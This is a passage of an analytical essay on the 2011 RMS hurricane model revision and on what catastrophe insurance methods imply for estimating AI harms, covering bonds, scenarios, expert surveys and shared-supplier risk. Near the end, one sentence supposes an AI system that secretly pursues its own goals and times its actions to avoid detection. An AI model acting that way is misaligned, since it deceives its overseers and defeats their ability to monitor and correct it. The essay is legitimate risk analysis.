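The change in modeled losses under the 2011 RMS hurricane model depended on the portfolio and the measure. Inland and commercial property had the largest increases. One reinsurance broker joked that the new model "makes Ohio a coastal state", according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011). Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) reported that most insurers' modeled losses rose by 20 to 100 percent. The broker Marsh estimated that extreme cases could range from a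 fall of 50 percent to a rise of 300 percent, according to Leader's Edge (2011).

In Florida, however, expected losses rose only 6.5 percent in the version that the state's commission approved, Insurance Journal reported. The commission does not review surge or near-term rates, so that version left out the two largest causes of the national increase.

A change in the exceedance curve also looks different depending on whether it is measured by size of loss or by probability. In Liberty Mutual's presentation, the 1-in-100-year loss went up 50 percent, but the probability of the old 1-in-100-year loss went up 150 percent. Taken literally, the yearly chance of the old loss rose from 1 percent to 2.5 percent, or 1 in 40 years. If the presenter meant that the probability rose *to* 150 percent of its old value, it would be 1.5 percent, or 1 in 67 years.

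Catastrophe bonds give a rough check on the two readings. Investors in these bonds lose money if a disaster exceeds a set threshold, so their expected loss depends on the probability of crossing it. *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (Nakada, 2011) reports that this expected loss doubled on average under version 11. That increase lies between the two readings and doesn't settle which is right.

### Reactions and prices

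Many insurers were skeptical. Michael Kerner of Zurich said he had essentially the same portfolio as the day before, and "nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed." Ryan Ogaard of RMS responded to such complaints by saying the company could not tone down its findings just because they were "hard to deal with."

Competitors used the disruption to promote their own models. AIR's chief executive, Ming Lee, told Insurance Journal (2011) that a dramatic change should be a "red flag" and that AIR updated its model in small steps. But *Understanding the Patterns & Complexity of U.S. Hurricane Model Changes* (Jensen, 2012) reports that AIR's recent update had also revised inland winds and significantly changed commercial damage functions.

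Guy Carpenter reported in 2012 that insurers were increasingly blending the results of several models. If two models give the same loss estimate and one estimate then rises by 50 percent, their average rises by only 25 percent. Blending makes estimates steadier, but it can't remove errors that the vendors share because they rely on the same short record.

Prices moved much less than the models' loss estimates. Reinsurance rates for large US property accounts rose a little over 10 percent in mid-2011, which a Munich Re executive attributed partly to version 11. That year's heavy losses from other disasters also pushed prices up. The economist Robert Hartwig said in PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates* (2012) that version 11 "wasn't the driving factor that many people thought it would be" in the January 2012 renewals.

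Catastrophe bond prices hardly moved. Investors had typically demanded a yearly return of twice the modeled expected loss plus 5 percentage points, or 7 percent for a bond with an expected loss of 1 percent. When version 11 doubled that expected loss to 2 percent, they still accepted about 7 percent. Nakada, an RMS executive, suggested that the old prices had included a margin for model error. Investors may also have doubted the new figures.

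### Do large swings show that a model is wrong?

Karen Clark & Company's *The Expanding Role of the Actuary in Catastrophe Loss Estimation and Management* (2012) attributes much of the volatility to scarce data rather than new science, because estimates converging on the truth should change less with each update. Where data are scarce, a vendor can greatly change its assumptions without contradicting the data.

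The 2006 increase fits this criticism. KCC counts 63 hurricane landfalls in Florida since 1900, including six significant ones in 2004 and 2005. Those six storms raised the state's long-term average by only about 8 percent, while modeled losses rose nearly 50 percent. Most of the increase in modeled losses came from a decision to give recent conditions more weight than the whole record.

But updates shrink steadily only if the model already contains the right mechanisms. Adding a missing mechanism can cause a large, justified change in the estimate. RMS raised storm surge's share of the industry's 100-year loss from 3 percent in its previous model to 12 percent in version 11, and Katrina had given it good reason to do so. Stability also doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, because a modeler could keep an estimate stable by ignoring all new evidence. Japan's magnitude limit was stable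 before the Tohoku earthquake, but it was badly wrong.

The cause of a change therefore matters more than its size. Clark's criticism is strong for the near-term rates and weaker for surge. Reversals matter too, because someone who weighs evidence well should not repeatedly raise an estimate and then lower it. RMS lowered its storm rates after the 2008 panel, raised them in version 11, and then generally lowered its view of risk in version 13, according to Insurance Insider's *RMS v13 lifts Florida long-term hurricane risk amid overall fall*. This suggests overreaction, but three changes are too few to prove it.

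A large swing in loss estimates sets a minimum on their uncertainty, whatever caused it. If an insurer's estimated 100-year loss rises from $100 million to $150 million while its property stays the same, at least one of the two estimates is wrong by $25 million or more.

### Characteristic events

Clark also criticized the PML itself. She said in PropertyCasualty360's *Karen Clark Discusses Cat Models and Risk Management* (2012) that insurers who used it to manage their risk were often surprised by larger losses, because it didn't show what a 100-year storm could do in a specific place. Lee, who by then ran the company Clark had founded, agreed that relying on single PML figures was "poor practice".

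KCC's alternative is the characteristic event, a fixed storm with a stated probability for a region. KCC chooses a return period, such as 100 or 250 years, then defines a typical hurricane of that rarity. The 100-year storm is Category 5 in Florida but only Category 3 in the Northeast, according to Insurance Journal (2012). In Texas it resembles the 1900 Galveston hurricane, with winds over land of up to 167 mph, according to Karen Clark & Company (2013).

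KCC then moves the storm's wind footprint along the coast in ten-mile steps. At each landfall point, it uses damage functions to calculate the loss on the insurer's properties. The resulting list of losses by location shows any dangerous concentration of property.

Suppose a coast is divided into 20 strips. Each year, a 100-year storm has a 1 percent chance of hitting the coast, and it is equally likely to make landfall in any strip. No other storms occur. Insurer A has most of its property in one strip, while insurer B has a larger portfolio spread evenly across all 20.

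| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the storm hits the worst strip | $500 million | $500 million |
| Loss if it hits any other strip | $20 million | $500 million |
| 100-year PML | $20 million | $500 million |
| Yearly chance of a $500 million loss | 0.05 percent | 1 percent |

Insurer A's concentration is clear from its characteristic-event loss but not from its PML. Even its 1,000-year PML is $20 million, because the large loss has a yearly chance of only 1 in 2,000. This difference between the measures also helps explain why, as Artemis reports, a company's 100-year characteristic-event loss is usually much greater than its 100-year PML.

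Insurer A's $500 million loss is rarer than a 100-year loss, because the storm's 1 percent chance of striking covers the whole region and insurer A loses that much only if it strikes that strip. Both insurers have the same worst case, but insurer B is 20 times as likely to suffer it. An insurer that looked only at the worst landfall point would miss this difference, so it still needs probabilities to decide how much protection to buy.

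The method still assumes that KCC knows how often storms of each strength occur. Yet KCC argues in its own slides that scientists don't know the probabilities of severe events in most regions. For the Northeast, the slides list nine hurricanes since 1900 and give wind speeds over land for only two. This lack of data is a strong argument against precise model results there, but it applies equally to KCC's choice of a 100-year storm.

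Insurance Journal (2013) reports that the events stay the same from year to year, which KCC presents as an advantage. KCC holds them fixed, so their stability doesn't mean the hazard is better known. Fixed events still help an insurer track its exposure, because when the storms and damage functions are unchanged, a higher loss means the insurer has taken on more or riskier property. Kerner could not draw that conclusion from version 11, which changed his results while his portfolio stayed the same.

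## What do these episodes imply for estimating harm from advanced AI?

Since late 2025, several groups have proposed using insurers' catastrophe methods to estimate harm from AI. Two of them cite hurricane and earthquake insurance as a precedent to copy, not as a warning. Drawing lessons for AI from the modeling errors in Katrina, Tohoku, Thailand and RMS's version 11 is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for the cost of an AI disaster than for its probability.

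### Proposals for pricing AI catastrophes

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) urges modeling firms such as Verisk and RMS to develop formal scenarios for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight). Each scenario would define an event, trace how losses spread between companies, and estimate probable maximum losses and 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year losses. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have already developed such scenarios for cyberattacks.

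Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a yearly government exercise modeled on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created the program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it pays most of insurers' terrorism losses above a threshold. Each year, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. Modeled losses from another attack, on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

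AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund, which would pay for the damage if a defined AI disaster occurred. In return, the developers would pay investors a yearly coupon, which would be lower for developers with better safety ratings.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, supply a mathematical framework. One team writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. They then repeat the process with new stories. The total loss up to time t follows a compound Poisson process:

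X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate. The mean yearly loss is that rate multiplied by the mean loss per event, which is a catastrophe model's average annual loss. In the toy table of three storms, 0.08 events a year with a mean loss of $2.875 billion give an average annual loss of $0.23 billion.

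### Costs are easier to estimate than probabilities

Insurers have some of what they need to estimate the cost of an AI disaster. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a bioweapon or a massive cyberattack would cause much the same kinds of damage whether or not AI played a part, and insurers already estimate such damage in other scenarios.

The yearly rates are much harder to estimate. By the calculation used earlier for a century without a great storm, three years of widespread AI use without a catastrophe would rule out only return periods shorter than about one year, assuming the danger stayed constant. The terrorism exercise mostly avoids this problem because insurers have to estimate only losses, not probabilities. The other proposals can't avoid it, because a 1-in-100-year loss is defined by its probability, and a bond needs an expected loss, which also depends on probabilities.

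Measuring what AI models can do does not supply the missing rates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at such measurements. The paper describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not outputs. The nearest equivalent in a hurricane model would be a storm's central pressure, which is not enough to estimate how often such storms strike or what they would destroy. The paper recommends mapping each step from the source of danger to the harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of the steps.

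### Missing mechanisms

*Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios enlarges the imagined group. An analyst who relies on past events might still notice some imagined catastrophes by chance. If the probability of noticing a given one is π, the analyst underestimates its contribution to the mean yearly loss by a fraction 1 − π on average. For example, the fourth event left out of the toy table contributes $0.16 billion a year, so an analyst with a 25 percent chance of noticing it would underestimate the yearly loss by $0.12 billion on average.

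This result assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge in *Dark Speculation* that there is "no reality check" on an imagined event. They allow for random errors in the loss estimates, which make the result less precise but don't bias it. They also warn that analysts who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the dangers nobody has imagined.

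In the insurance episodes, modelers or insurers knew of most of the dangers they left out, or could easily have known, so lack of imagination was seldom the main problem. Many AI scenarios have already been published, so the equivalent mistake would be to leave out a disputed scenario because nobody can estimate its probability well. That would give it a probability of zero, as Japan's hazard maps did for magnitude 9 earthquakes on the Japan Trench.

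Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to include such doubts. They observe that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an arithmetical mistake. The total probability therefore averages over both possibilities:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

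Suppose a model gives a disaster a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 50. The total is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195, or about 1 in 510. Slightly more than half of this comes from the case in which the model is wrong. The table keeps the 5 percent chance of error and changes the other numbers:

| Model's estimate | True figure if the model is wrong | Total probability |
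|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 510 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 52 |

Making the model's estimate a thousand times smaller only halves the total, so a very low estimate is of little use unless the model behind it is very reliable. Ord and colleagues developed this argument for risks with very low estimates and tested it on safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A small chance of error changes a high estimate much less, as the last row shows.

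Neither the formula nor the record of Katrina, Tohoku and the Thai floods gives the chance that a model is wrong. Those disasters are well known because the models failed, so they can't show how often models fail in general.

### Shared AI suppliers

The closest parallel between the insurance episodes and AI is accumulation risk. Many businesses now depend on a few AI companies, much as carmakers depended on Thai suppliers in 2011. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 80 percent of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60 percent of the cloud computing that AI agents run on.

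Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim caused by AI. The average loss is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the 100-year loss is only about $18 million.

Now suppose that 800 of the clients rely on three model providers in equal shares. Each provider has a 1 percent yearly chance of a failure that produces a claim from every client relying on it. The average loss is still $10 million, so an insurer that knew only the average would not see the difference. But there is now a 3 percent chance each year that at least one provider fails, and the 100-year loss is about $270 million.

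The example exaggerates the danger by assuming that every client of a failed provider makes a claim. Trout and colleagues note that most companies that build AI applications keep a backup from another provider, and each provider offers several types of model with different weaknesses. But backups help less against a weakness that all providers share. An insurer also can't spread this risk by covering clients in different countries, as it can with floods, because a faulty model can fail everywhere at once.

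As in Thailand, insurers struggle to find out which suppliers their clients depend on. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers can't see which models their clients use or for what, and that no insurer has credibly priced the risk of one failure hitting many clients at once. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Exclusions protect insurers that can't estimate the probability of a loss, but their clients then bear the losses. Insurers could start by asking clients which models and cloud services they use, which would be easier than estimating how often those services will fail.

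### Unstable estimates and the price of a bond

AI Frontiers' proposal for an AI catastrophe bond assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year. The coupon would be the expected loss plus four to six times that amount, for a total of 10 to 14 percent. Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly two to five, and the proposal uses a higher range because AI risk is new and uncertain. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. This is small compared with possible losses, since CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single legal settlement.

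The 2 percent is an assumption, not a model's output, so a later estimate could easily be very different. If the expected loss doubled, as it did on average for catastrophe bonds under version 11, and investors kept the same multiples, the coupon would rise to between 20 and 28 percent. The same $50 million would then buy only about $180 million to $250 million of cover. A developer could lose half its cover, or pay twice as much to keep it, even if its AI systems hadn't changed.

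Investors might not apply the formula so strictly, since they accepted roughly the same return after version 11 as before. This also weakens AI Frontiers' argument that a lack of buyers would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might stay away because they distrusted the estimate, or because an AI disaster would probably cut the value of their technology shares at the same time. The proposal mentions this link with the stock market. Trout and colleagues add that someone must still do the costly work of assessing the risk before a bond can be sold.

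### Expert surveys

There is no record of AI disasters, so estimates of their probability rest largely on expert judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The failings of RMS's Bermuda panel are therefore a reason to run expert surveys about AI risk more carefully rather than abandon them.

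A survey of AI researchers can be as one-sided as the Bermuda panel, because people who think AI is dangerous may be more likely to work on its safety or to answer questions about it. People who work for AI companies may tend to see less danger.

The choice of experts matters even more for AI than for hurricanes if the experts' answers differ by large factors. Suppose four experts put the probability of a disaster at 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 percent. The ordinary average is 6.5 percent, but the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest number, is 1.8 percent. Leaving out the most worried expert cuts the ordinary average to 2 percent. Readers would learn much more from seeing all four answers than from any one of these summaries.

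The choices a survey offers can also influence its result. Organizers of AI surveys could check for this as Pielke did with RMS's 2008 panel, by replacing the experts' answers with random choices. If a questionnaire offered only 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent as answers, random choices would average about 17 percent, so an average near 17 percent from the experts would be weak evidence of what they believed.

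Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods that include calibration, which means checking how well experts' stated confidence matches their accuracy. This clearly improves on the Bermuda meeting, though an expert who does well on questions with known answers may not do as well on unprecedented disasters. *Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the people who write the scenarios independent of those who estimate the probabilities, which would make it harder for one organization to influence both the scenarios and the estimates.

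### Fixed scenarios without a return period

Karen Clark's characteristic-event method can be only partly applied to AI. Her firm uses hurricane records to define a 100-year storm. AI has no comparable records, so calling an AI scenario a "1 percent event" would present a guess as a measurement.

A fixed scenario is still useful without a probability. An insurer could calculate each year what it would lose if a leading model provider stopped working for a week. If the estimated loss rose from $20 million to $60 million, the insurer would know that its clients had become more dependent on that provider, or that it had sold them more cover. The terrorism exercise doesn't allow this comparison, because the Treasury has used a new scenario every year since at least 2020. A government exercise for AI could repeat one scenario each year to track exposure and add a new one to look for dangers that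 earlier scenarios left out.

Even a repeated scenario would be harder to interpret than one of Clark's storms, because the damage from a week without AI depends on how companies use it, and that changes quickly.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Hurricane rates change slowly enough that a century of records is useful, but AI changes much faster. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks coding agents can complete without human help is doubling about every four months. At that pace, task length grows eightfold during a one-year insurance policy. Task length doesn't measure harm, but claims from two years ago come from much weaker systems. Testing a near-term hurricane rate takes about 30 years, and no AI system will stay the same for that long.

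People also respond to AI risks in ways that change the probabilities. Developers can fix a flaw within days, and Trout and colleagues argue that frequently rebuilding the technology gives hidden weaknesses less time to accumulate. But a new model can create danger even if it has no flaw. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in every major operating system, so Anthropic at first restricted access to give defenders time to repair their software.

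These changes conflict with the compound Poisson model's assumption that events arrive at a constant rate. *Dark Speculation* allows new risks to appear at different times, but each then keeps a constant rate. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that random arrivals may be a suitable way to model an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals, because it would avoid revealing when it was likely to act. Their argument supports unpredictable timing, but the rate could still change as AI systems become more capable.

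Catastrophe modeling and AI risk estimation differ most in the worst outcomes they must consider. Insurers improve their models by studying claims after disasters, although Naik reports that tornadoes, hailstorms and floods remain hard to model. Nobody could do this after human extinction. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that insuring smaller disasters with related causes might help control the risk. That depends on how closely the causes are related. For example, better estimates of losses from cloud outages would do little to help estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system.

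### Nuclear and terrorism insurance

Insurers have sometimes estimated risk well with very little data. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies about one incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate, unlike the government's, was the right order of magnitude. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to the insurers' engineering staff and their inspections of the plants.

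This is good evidence that a short record does not make estimation hopeless. But an estimate of the right order of magnitude can still be several times too high or too low, and an estimate of serious incidents does not establish the probability of the worst accidents. Reactors also changed far more slowly than AI systems do. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in showing that insurers can handle AI risk. The nearest equivalent of a plant inspection would be a test of an AI system's behavior, but Touzet and colleagues list how laboratory tests relate to real-world risk as a subject for future research.

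Terrorism insurance supports the narrower conclusion that insurers can estimate the losses in a terrorism scenario and sell cover without agreeing on how likely the attack is. In late 2001, many people thought that insurers could not cover terrorism, but they now do so throughout the United States. They have government backing, however, so the market's survival is not evidence that they have priced the probability correctly. Trout and colleagues call the government program a subsidy and cite evidence of moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss.

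### Do model failures mean that AI is more dangerous than estimated?

Models of rare disasters have erred in both directions. They underestimated Katrina and Tohoku, but the near-term hurricane models predicted more US landfalls than occurred from 2006 to 2010. A history of errors is a reason to widen the range around an estimate of harm from AI, but it doesn't show whether the estimate should be higher or lower.

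Doubt about the model raises a very low estimate, because the true probability can't be much lower but could be much higher. This applies less to AI since, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out, people who warn of an AI disaster claim probabilities that are far from tiny. Suppose a forecaster estimates 5 percent and accepts a 20 percent chance that the reasoning is flawed. The combined estimate rises to 6 percent if the forecaster would otherwise believe 10 percent, and falls to 4.2 percent if the alternative is 1 percent. To know which correction is right, the forecaster needs evidence about the mechanism that the estimate left out or exaggerated.
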